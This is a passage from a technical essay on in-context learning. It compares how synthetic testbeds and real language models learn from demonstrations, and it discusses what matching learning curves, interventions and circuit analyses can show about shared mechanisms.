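Here $y_i$ is an observed probability, $\hat y_i$ the fitted one, $\bar y$ the average observed probability and $N$ the number of points. An error of 3% means the typical miss is 3% of the average observed probability. Interpolation error is measured after fitting the whole curve, and extrapolation error after fitting only the start and predicting the rest.

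The table gives both in percent. The last three columns are averages calculated from the errors they list for each model.

| Formula | Whole curve | From first 5% | From first 10% | From first 20% | From first 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.74 | 6.21 | 4.15 | 3.42 | 2.88 |
| Bounded power law | 2.72 | 11.38 | 5.72 | 3.56 | 2.87 |
| Logistic | 2.68 | 8.14 | 6.11 | 3.54 | 2.86 |
| Bayesian | 2.79 | 4.93 | 4.39 | 3.47 | 2.95 |

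All four formulas fit the whole curve almost equally well. The Bayesian law was clearly best at predicting the rest of the curve from its first 5%, which Arora and colleagues count in its favor. But that advantage disappeared once the fit included 10% of the curve, and by 50% the Bayesian law had a slightly larger error than the others.

The number of free parameters also affects extrapolation. Arora and colleagues simplified the Bayesian law by assuming that each hidden Markov model assigns the same probability to examples from any of the other four. Without this assumption, the error on the whole curve fell slightly, to 2.69%, but the error when extrapolating from the first 5% of it rose to 18.2%. A flexible formula can therefore fit a curve closely even if its parameters are meaningless.

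The recovered priors were noisy but roughly uniform, like the true ones, and came closer to uniform with longer demonstrations. This is encouraging, but it is not a very demanding test. The five hidden Markov models played the same role in the corpus, so a fit that treated them alike for any reason would have given roughly uniform priors. A harder test would be to make one hidden Markov model ten times as common as another and see whether the fitted priors recover that ratio.

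An experiment with further training provides some of this evidence. After enough additional training on only one of the hidden Markov models, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to that one. The shift took more training when the model being trained was larger. The fitted per-example probabilities changed too, so the experiment did not isolate the prior. Fitted efficiency also generally rose with the length of each demonstration, as one would expect.

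### How well they fit real models

Arora and colleagues fitted the same formulas to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Two of their datasets measure capabilities: CREAK, which has factual claims to judge true or false, and LogiQA, which has multiple-choice logic questions. They used 50 long prompts for each model and dataset. Because many models got worse near the end of their input, they dropped the last 10% of each curve.

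Averaged over the seven models, the Bayesian law's error was 7.0% on CREAK and 12.2% on LogiQA, and the logistic formula's was 6.7% and 12.1%. Both formulas' errors are well above those on GINC, perhaps partly because 50 prompts give a noisy average. The formulas again did about equally well, and Arora and colleagues decline to conclude that language models are Bayesian learners. Their results for real models do not include a test of extrapolation, the one area where the Bayesian law had shown a clear advantage.

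The fitted parameters are also hard to interpret. The table compares the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Parameter | CREAK, base | CREAK, instruct | LogiQA, base | LogiQA, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling ($P_+$) | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Efficiency ($K$) | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 1.54 |

Instruction tuning appeared to roughly halve learning efficiency on one dataset and multiply it by 46 on the other. But $K$ can't measure how efficiently a model learns a task it never learns, and the base model may not have learned either one. CREAK has two possible answers and LogiQA has four, and the base model's ceilings are close to what guessing among them would give. Its curves may mostly show it learning which words count as answers. The base model also got worse in long prompts, which could have lowered its fitted ceilings.

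Bertsch and colleagues found a related effect in stronger models. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations from Clinic-150, this time without restricting the answers to valid labels. Accuracy leveled off fairly early, but the models gave fewer and fewer invalid labels. Part of the gain from demonstrations therefore came from learning the list of labels.

### A comparison based on shape

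Arora and colleagues fitted the same formulas to GINC and to real models but did not use the parameters to judge whether GINC resembles them. A test that did so could work as follows:

1. Choose tasks with the same number of classes in both systems, and use unrelated labels and randomly drawn demonstrations.
2. At each $n$, record the right label's share of the probability that goes to valid labels. Report the total probability of valid labels as a separate curve.
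3. Rescale this share $p(n)$ so that guessing among $C$ classes gives zero and certainty gives one: $q(n)=\dfrac{p(n)-1/C}{1-1/C}$.
4. Fit the same formula to both curves, using only the first part, and check its predictions for the rest.
5. Compare the shape parameters, with intervals from repeated draws of prompts and, for the testbed, repeated training runs.

Some parameters don't need to match. A demonstration in GINC may carry much more or much less evidence than a film review, which would stretch or compress the curve along the horizontal axis. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, this changes only $\gamma$, so the starting log odds $b$ and the exponent $\alpha$ are better measures of shape. The floor and the ceiling mainly reflect how hard the task is.

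An example with invented numbers shows why the endpoints are not enough. Both curves have a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9, and start with $b=-4$. In the testbed, each demonstration adds the same amount of evidence, with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0$. In the real model, each successive demonstration adds less, with $\gamma=2$ and $\alpha=0.5$.

| Demonstrations | Testbed | Real model |
|---|---|---|
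| 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Compared only at 0 and 16 demonstrations, the real model and the testbed match perfectly. But the real model gets halfway from floor to ceiling after four demonstrations, and the testbed after eight. Counting two testbed demonstrations as one aligns these midpoints, but the curves still differ. The testbed is then at 0.55 when the real model is at 0.59, and at 0.89 when the real model is at 0.84. These differences correspond to the difference in $\alpha$.

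With 250 independent test queries, the number Bertsch and colleagues used, an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. A gap of five or six points at one position would be only weak evidence of a real difference, so the comparison has to combine many positions and many prompts.

### Why a matching curve is weak evidence

Many different learners produce curves that rise and level off. Consider one that only copies: it answers correctly if the prompt contains an example of the query's class and fails otherwise. If all $C$ classes are equally common, its accuracy after $n$ random demonstrations is

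$$1-\left(1-\frac1C\right)^n$$

The copying learner reaches 95% accuracy after 17 demonstrations with six classes and after 451 with 151 classes. The saturation points in the study by Bertsch and colleagues are higher, at 50 to 100 demonstrations for six classes and 750 to 1,000 for 151, but they also rise steeply with the number of classes. The copying learner therefore reproduces this trend without doing Bayesian inference over tasks.

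Class frequencies can change the shape of the curve even if the learner stays the same. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives this for training data. Errors fall exponentially when all situations are equally common and as a power law when their frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. The same reasoning applies to the copying learner's demonstrations. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) notes that kernel regression, a standard statistical method, can also produce power-law curves as training data grow. A power law in both a testbed and a real model therefore does not show that they learn in the same way.

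Averaging across tasks can have a similar effect. If performance on individual tasks jumps at different numbers of demonstrations, the average rises gradually, and fitting the average could give a large $\alpha$ that describes none of the tasks. Fitting each task separately avoids this but requires more data.

Accuracy might not show any of the differences in the invented example. The right label's average probability is above one half from the start, so if every query in a two-class task matched that average, both systems would score 100% at every number of demonstrations.

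Chance levels also distort the usual definition of saturation, which is reaching 95% of maximum accuracy. For a model with a maximum accuracy of 90%, that threshold is 85.5%. On a two-class task, where guessing gives 50%, the model reaches the threshold after 89% of its possible improvement over guessing. With 151 classes, it needs 95% of that improvement. The definition can therefore explain part of the later saturation in tasks with many classes. Measuring saturation on the rescaled curve $q(n)$ removes this problem.

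The test becomes more demanding if the same parameters have to explain several curves. For example, researchers could estimate $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ from a testbed's responses to unrelated labels and take $b$ for flipped labels from how rare label reversals were in its training data. The formula then predicts how many flipped demonstrations the model needs before the flipped task becomes the more likely one:

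$$n_{\text{switch}}=\left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In a real model, $b$ is unknown, but researchers could estimate it from one set of flipped prompts and predict the results on another. They can also test how the effect of order changes with the number of demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues found that reordering 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many answers as reordering 10. A testbed tuned to match the rise in accuracy would not necessarily match this decline in order sensitivity.

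## Does matching behavior show that a testbed works by the same mechanism?

Researchers build testbeds mainly to find out how in-context learning works, because a computation is far easier to trace in a small network than in a large one. Their findings apply to language models only if testbeds and language models work in the same way. The usual evidence for this is similar behavior, but there is reason to be cautious about it, because an LSTM, which has no attention, learned from GINC's prompts better than the transformers did.

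### What one match is worth

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine the same inference in neuroscience. Researchers who compare artificial networks with brains usually argue that if a network's output correlates with human behavior or brain activity, the network does what humans do. Guest and Martin object that this conditional is backwards. A network that does what humans do should produce similar data, but so might a network that does something else. Inferring the mechanism from the match is therefore a fallacy, called affirming the consequent.

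Their example is two mantelpiece clocks that look identical from the outside, one clockwork and one digital. Both tell the time, but opening the clockwork one doesn't show how the digital one works.

Guest and Martin also notice that researchers count matching behavior as evidence that a network resembles a brain, but don't count mismatches as evidence against it. When a network misclassifies images that no person would get wrong, researchers tend to propose adjustments to the network and keep the claim of resemblance. The comparison between GINC and GPT-3 was one-sided in the same way.

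A match can still be evidence without being proof. Let $M$ be the claim that a testbed's models share the mechanism of real ones, and let $S$ be the observation that they show some signature of real models. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(M\mid S)}{p(\text{not }M\mid S)}=\frac{p(S\mid M)}{p(S\mid \text{not }M)}\times\frac{p(M)}{p(\text{not }M)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the match changes the odds. Its numerator is how often the same mechanism would produce the signature, an inference from mechanism to behavior, as Guest and Martin recommend. Its denominator, which the fallacy leaves out, is how often a different mechanism would produce the same signature.

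The table shows the claim's probability after a match, assuming that it starts at 20% and that a shared mechanism would always produce the signature.

| Share of rival mechanisms that also produce the signature | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a shared mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 22% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 10% | 10 | 71% |
| 1% | 100 | 96% |

Accuracy that rises with the number of demonstrations probably belongs in the top row. The denominator is always a guess because nobody has a complete list of rival mechanisms. Researchers can improve the guess by running the test on systems that clearly work differently, such as an LSTM, a nearest-neighbor classifier or a program that only counts labels. If most of them pass, the signature is weak evidence that the testbed works by the same mechanism.

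A testbed's failure to reproduce a behavior can be more informative than a match. If a shared mechanism produces the behavior 95% of the time and other mechanisms produce it 90% of the time, a match raises the odds of a shared mechanism by only 6%, while a failure cuts them in half. A failure does not rule out a shared mechanism, because a testbed can also fail by being too small or lacking the necessary tokens.

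### Do the signatures add up?

One reply is that researchers can test many signatures at once. Ecologists have developed this into a method. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) describes it as a general strategy for simulations built from many interacting individuals, in which researchers look for a model that reproduces several observed patterns together. Many simulated forests might have the right number of trees, for example, but fewer will also have the right mix of ages and the right spacing.

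How much it helps to match several patterns depends on whether the patterns are independent. Suppose a testbed matches five patterns, each of which half of the rival mechanisms produce, and the starting probability that it shares few-shot prompting's mechanism is 20%. If the patterns are independent among the rivals, only one rival in 32 produces all five, and the probability rises to 89%. If the same half of the rivals produces all five, the first match raises the probability to 33% and the other four add nothing.

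A single mechanism can produce several few-shot signatures. The discounted label count from the section on order and frequency biases ignores the query, yet it produces majority-label bias, recency bias and sensitivity to order. With unequal starting counts, it also produces common-token bias. A testbed that matched all four signatures might have learned only to keep a running tally of labels, so the four matches should count as little more evidence than one.

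Following flipped labels and learning unrelated ones are harder to classify. In PaLM, instruction tuning moved them in opposite directions, while symbol tuning improved both. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also improved both, by fine-tuning SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, on exercises that define a label, term or rule and then ask questions that can be answered only from the definition. Compared with the same amount of training on the original documents, the exercises raised accuracy with unrelated, made-up labels by 17.6 points on question types, 17.2 on DBpedia topics and 3.7 on Yahoo topics. Accuracy with flipped labels also rose on all three datasets.

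The exercises did not change the model's tendency to copy from similar examples, which Yang, Guo and colleagues measured with a separate task. This is direct evidence that one kind of prompt use can change while another does not. However, it comes from one small model, and two abilities that change together under one change in training may change separately under another.

Another way to look for overlap is to compare what simple mechanisms predict. The table lists the predictions of four idealized mechanisms, assuming balanced two-class prompts.

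| Mechanism | Reordering the examples | Flipping every label | Unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting labels, with more weight on recent ones | Changes the answer | Accuracy stays at chance | Chance |
| Copying the label of the most similar example | No effect | Reverses answers from the start | Above chance |
| One gradient step on a linear model that starts at zero | No effect | Reverses answers from the start | Above chance |
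| Choosing from stored tasks that include no reversal | No effect | Keeps the usual answers | Chance |
| Base language models, for comparison | Changes some answers | Reverses answers after enough examples, in some models | Above chance, mainly in larger models |

Together, the three tests rule out each of these mechanisms in its pure form, which supports the ecologists' strategy. But copying and the gradient step have the same result in every column, so repeating these tests cannot distinguish between them.

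### Gradient descent as a test case

The gradient step in the table is a serious proposal that came out of regression testbeds. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a network: it repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Von Oswald and colleagues, and separately Akyürek and colleagues, showed that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out such adjustments on a small linear model represented inside it, while its own weights stay fixed. If $W$ is that inner model and $\eta$ the step size, a step on $N$ demonstrations with squared error changes it by

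$$\Delta W=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-Wx_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* argues that language models do not work this way. Equivalent algorithms must react identically when the examples are reordered. The sum above has the same value in any order, but a language model's predictions change, so the two are not equivalent. The logic is sound, since a mechanism can be ruled out when a behavior it implies is missing, but whether the argument succeeds depends on how strictly one defines the mechanism.

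One objection is that gradient descent can also process examples one at a time, as the construction by Akyürek and colleagues does. The result then depends on order, as it does under the causal rule that Ding and colleagues derived. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi anticipated this objection in their paper and replied with the comparison described earlier, in which reordering the examples affected prompting more than gradient training. But they trained LLaMA's own weights, whereas the proposal is about an inner model that nobody has located.

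They tried to approximate the inner model by training only the value matrices of a single middle or deep layer. These matrices determine what information attention passes on. The results still differed from prompting. They acknowledge that they could not search every subset of the weights, so one they did not test may be suitable.

They also acknowledge that the hypothesis they test may be too strong. It requires equivalence for any weights that pretraining produces and for every well-defined task. Their argument does not rule out a weaker claim, such as that some models do something like gradient descent on some tasks.

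Exact equality is too strict a standard for equivalence to batch gradient descent. Chlon and colleagues found that small transformers with positional encodings still react very slightly to reordering, even when trained on sequences whose order carries no information. Such a network would fail the standard even if it approximated batch gradient descent almost perfectly. A language model might also combine an order-independent learning rule with a positional bias, so it would be more useful to measure how much of the order sensitivity remains after removing that bias.

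The paper's other comparisons show that prompting differs from ordinary fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues listed the ten most probable next tokens after each procedure. The lists from two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders were more similar to each other than either was to the list from a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning also worked poorly with few examples. On AG News, LLaMA-7B reached 42% accuracy after training on eight examples and 69% after training on 512, with any next token allowed as an answer. This is strong evidence against the idea that a prompt works like fine-tuning the whole model, but weaker evidence against an inner linear model, which has far fewer weights to overfit.

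Their most important criticism is about training. Regression testbeds usually train models on sequences of input-output pairs from the same family of tasks used for testing. Language models learn from running text, so if a model in a regression testbed learns to perform gradient descent, it may be solving a training problem that language models never face. GINC avoids much of this problem because its models train on documents and receive few-shot prompts only at test time.

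Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA's weights with those in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues. If the construction were scaled to the size of LLaMA, more than 99.99% of the entries in the matrices that compare tokens would be zero. LLaMA's matrices have far fewer near-zero entries. This shows that LLaMA doesn't use that particular set of weights, but many different weights can compute the same function.

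### Comparing the insides

If matching behavior doesn't show which mechanism a model uses, the next step is to look inside both kinds of model. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) did this for Markov chains. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state chains and compared the networks' predictions with those of four ideal predictors.

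The predictors differ in what they count and whether they memorize the training chains. In the sequence A B A C A B A, a predictor that counts single symbols favors A, which appears four times out of seven. One that counts neighboring pairs favors B, because the sequence ends in A and B followed A two times out of three. A memorizing predictor can use either kind of count to infer which training chain produced the sequence, and then predicts from that chain's stored probabilities.

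As in the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues, the networks moved from memorizing to generalizing as the number of training chains grew.

To find the circuits behind these strategies, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one connection at a time with an average and measured how much the predictions changed. The pair-counting networks used an induction head, a well-known two-layer circuit. The first layer records which symbol came before each symbol. The second finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and copies whatever came next. The networks that memorized from pairs built a summary of the whole sequence, which steered the later layers. Gibson and colleagues call this summary a task vector, a term researchers also use for patterns in transformers trained on GINC.

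On a long sequence from a training chain, a memorizing network and a generalizing one make nearly the same predictions, because the frequencies counted in the sequence approach the chain's true probabilities. Their predictions differ on sequences from new chains, but even perfect predictions there do not show which circuit a network uses. Gibson and colleagues showed, using a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, that this circuit can also generalize optimally in certain architectures. So two mechanisms can, at least in principle, produce the same ideal behavior in one of the simplest testbeds.

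Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the corresponding parts in language models. They studied Llama, Qwen and Yi models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, using eight-shot classification prompts. Each attention head adds a vector $a$ to the model's internal state. Each label word $y$ has its own output vector $u_y$, and a state that points further in that direction makes the word more probable. They gave every head two scores:

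$$\text{TR}=\lVert Pa\rVert,\qquad \text{TL}=\frac{1}{\text{TR}}\,\operatorname*{mean}_{y\neq y^*}\;a^{\top}(u_{y^*}-u_y)$$

$P$ projects $a$ onto the space spanned by the label vectors, and $y^*$ is the correct label. The task-recognition score, TR, is high for a head that promotes the labels in general. The task-learning score, TL, is high for a head that favors the correct label over the others.

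As an invented example, let the vectors for "Positive" and "Negative" be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with Positive the right answer. A head that adds (2, 2, 0) has a TR of 2.8, but its TL is zero because it promotes both labels equally. A head that adds (3, 1, 4) has a TR of 3.2 and a TL of 0.63. The third component, 4, affects neither score because both label vectors are zero there.

Induction heads were mostly task recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, in roughly the top 20% for task recognition but only the top 50% for task learning, about where randomly chosen heads would rank.

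The format of few-shot prompts can explain this. In a Markov chain testbed, the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one are direct evidence about the next symbol. In a sentiment prompt, the last token before the answer is usually a colon, and every label in the prompt came after a colon. An induction head that attends to the tokens after earlier colons therefore picks up all the labels, right and wrong. This gives the language model only a list of possible answers, whereas the same operation is enough to produce the answer in the testbed.

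These studies establish a correspondence between individual parts of the models. Large language models and transformers trained on Markov chains both contain heads with the same attention pattern. The Markov testbed has no counterpart to the task-learning heads, because its sequences do not pair inputs with labels. In a testbed that does, it would be natural to look for the similarity-weighted heads that Yu and Ananiadou found.

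A high task-learning score also doesn't show that a head used the demonstrations. With ordinary labels, a head could score well from the sentiment of the query alone. Yang, Cho and Inoue also disabled heads and corrupted the demonstrations, and such tests are better evidence than the ranking.

### A task on which copying gives the wrong answer

In most few-shot tests, a model that copies from a similar example gives the same answer as one that has learned a rule. Yang, Guo and colleagues designed a task where the answers differ. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words, such as *-il* for small, *-or* for big, *-um* for one and *-nak* for many. It then shows the forms for "small one", "small many" and "big one", and asks for "big many" with the new word *wug*. A model that combines the definitions answers *wug-or-nak*, while one that copies the second ending from "big one" answers *wug-or-um*.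 The meanings of the endings change in every prompt, so the model cannot have learned the answer in pretraining.

Of the 17 models tested, six favored the copied form, eight favored the correct one, and three did not clearly favor either. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B mostly got the form right.

To find out which part of the prompt controlled the answer, they stopped the model from attending to that part when it produced its answer, without deleting the text. They measured the effect on the margin

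$$m=\ln p(\text{correct form})-\ln p(\text{copied form})$$

The table shows four of the models. The first three result columns are percentages. The copied form's share is calculated from the probabilities of the two competing forms. The last two columns, which come from a separate run, give the change in $m$.

| Model | Copied form's share | Correct form ranked first of four | Correct form written without options | Blocking the ending in the closest example | Blocking the requested value ("many") |
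|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 80 | 7 | 3 | +5.34 | −1.59 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 58 | 11 | 1 | +2.94 | −3.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9 | 86 | 43 | +1.86 | −7.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 95 | 72 | +1.00 | −7.84 |

The ending in the closest example mattered most in the copying models, while the requested value mattered most in the others. Blocking unrelated lines changed little, so the effect did not come from disrupting the prompt in general. In two cases, blocking a single item reversed the model's preference. Blocking the closest ending made Pythia-2.8B prefer the correct form, and blocking the requested value made Qwen3-8B prefer the copied one.

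Yang, Guo and colleagues then followed OLMo-2-7B through pretraining. The requested value began to influence the model's answers more than the closest ending somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens. Accuracy on the four options passed the chance level of 25% only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 1.8 trillion on a new set of prompts. When given no options, the model wrote the correct form on 15% of prompts only after about 3.6 trillion tokens. So for a long stretch of training, an accuracy test would have shown the model still failing, even though a different part of the prompt now had more influence on its answers.

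Some of this delay follows from how the two thresholds work, because the requested value can have the larger effect while the copied form is still more probable. OLMo-2-1B ended training in that state, with effects of 3.18 and 2.94, and the correct form ranked first on only 11% of prompts. But the choice of threshold alone can't easily explain a delay of several hundred billion tokens.

The order of events also varied. OLMo-3 and Comma, another open model, showed the same order as OLMo-2-7B, but in an older OLMo model, the balance changed sign repeatedly and settled only after accuracy had started to rise. When the researchers replaced the made-up words and endings with short codes, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy rose above chance after just 143 billion tokens. When they fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B directly on the task, accuracy rose at the same time as the shift or before it.

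Changing the training data gave stronger evidence about causes. In SmolLM2-360M, penalizing ten attention heads that favored copying cut their attention to the closest ending to almost nothing, but the model still never wrote the correct form. The larger SmolLM2-1.7B went through a further stage of pretraining in which artificial documents that define endings and then use them replaced 3% of the text. After 50 million tokens, the copied form's share had dropped from 82% to nearly zero, and by the end the model almost always wrote the correct form. However, training larger models on such documents did not reliably improve their performance on other tests of combining rules.

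Even this task does not prove that the successful models apply a rule. A model could also produce the correct form by choosing each ending by a vote among the examples, in which an example gets one vote for each requested word it contains. For the second ending of "big many", *-nak* gets two votes, from "many" and "small many", and *-um* gets one, from "big one". The same kind of vote picks *-or* as the first ending. The similarity-weighted heads described by Yu and Ananiadou would do something close to this.

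Removing the single-word definitions would leave the second endings tied at one vote each, but a model that could work out the rule from the combined forms should still succeed. Yang, Guo and colleagues tested this version along with several other changes to the prompt. Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo-2-7B ranked the correct form first on at least 45% of prompts in every version except this one. This result is consistent with voting, but also with a model that applies rules only when the prompt states them outright.

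### Choosing better criteria

A good criterion is based on a list of possible mechanisms and what each one predicts. Suppose 90% of networks that combine information would pass the endings task, but only 5% of networks that copy would. If copying is the main alternative, passing makes the odds that a network combines information 18 times higher.

The test must also differ from the training data. A testbed trained on documents that define and combine endings would probably pass, just as SmolLM2-1.7B did, but the match would show only that the network had learned what its designers put into the corpus. Researchers could train on a compositional corpus such as Hahn and Goyal's, leave out documents of this kind, and check whether the ability still appears.

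Interventions add predictions that a testbed is less likely to match by accident. Researchers can block the closest demonstration, disable the induction heads or restart the position numbers in both networks, then check whether the answers change in the same direction and by a similar amount. Each intervention needs a control, such as blocking an unrelated line or disabling the same number of random heads, because almost any damage lowers accuracy. Blocking parts of the prompt is the easiest intervention to apply to both networks, since it does not require them to have matching heads.

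Even when a testbed and a language model respond alike to interventions, "the same mechanism" can mean several things. Guest and Martin point out that a programmer can know which algorithm a program uses without knowing what the processor does to run it. Likewise, two transformers may both weight labels by similarity but use different heads in different layers. Anyone who claims that a testbed shares a mechanism with language models should therefore specify whether they share the rule that turns demonstrations into an answer, the parts of the prompt that control it, or the circuit that computes it.
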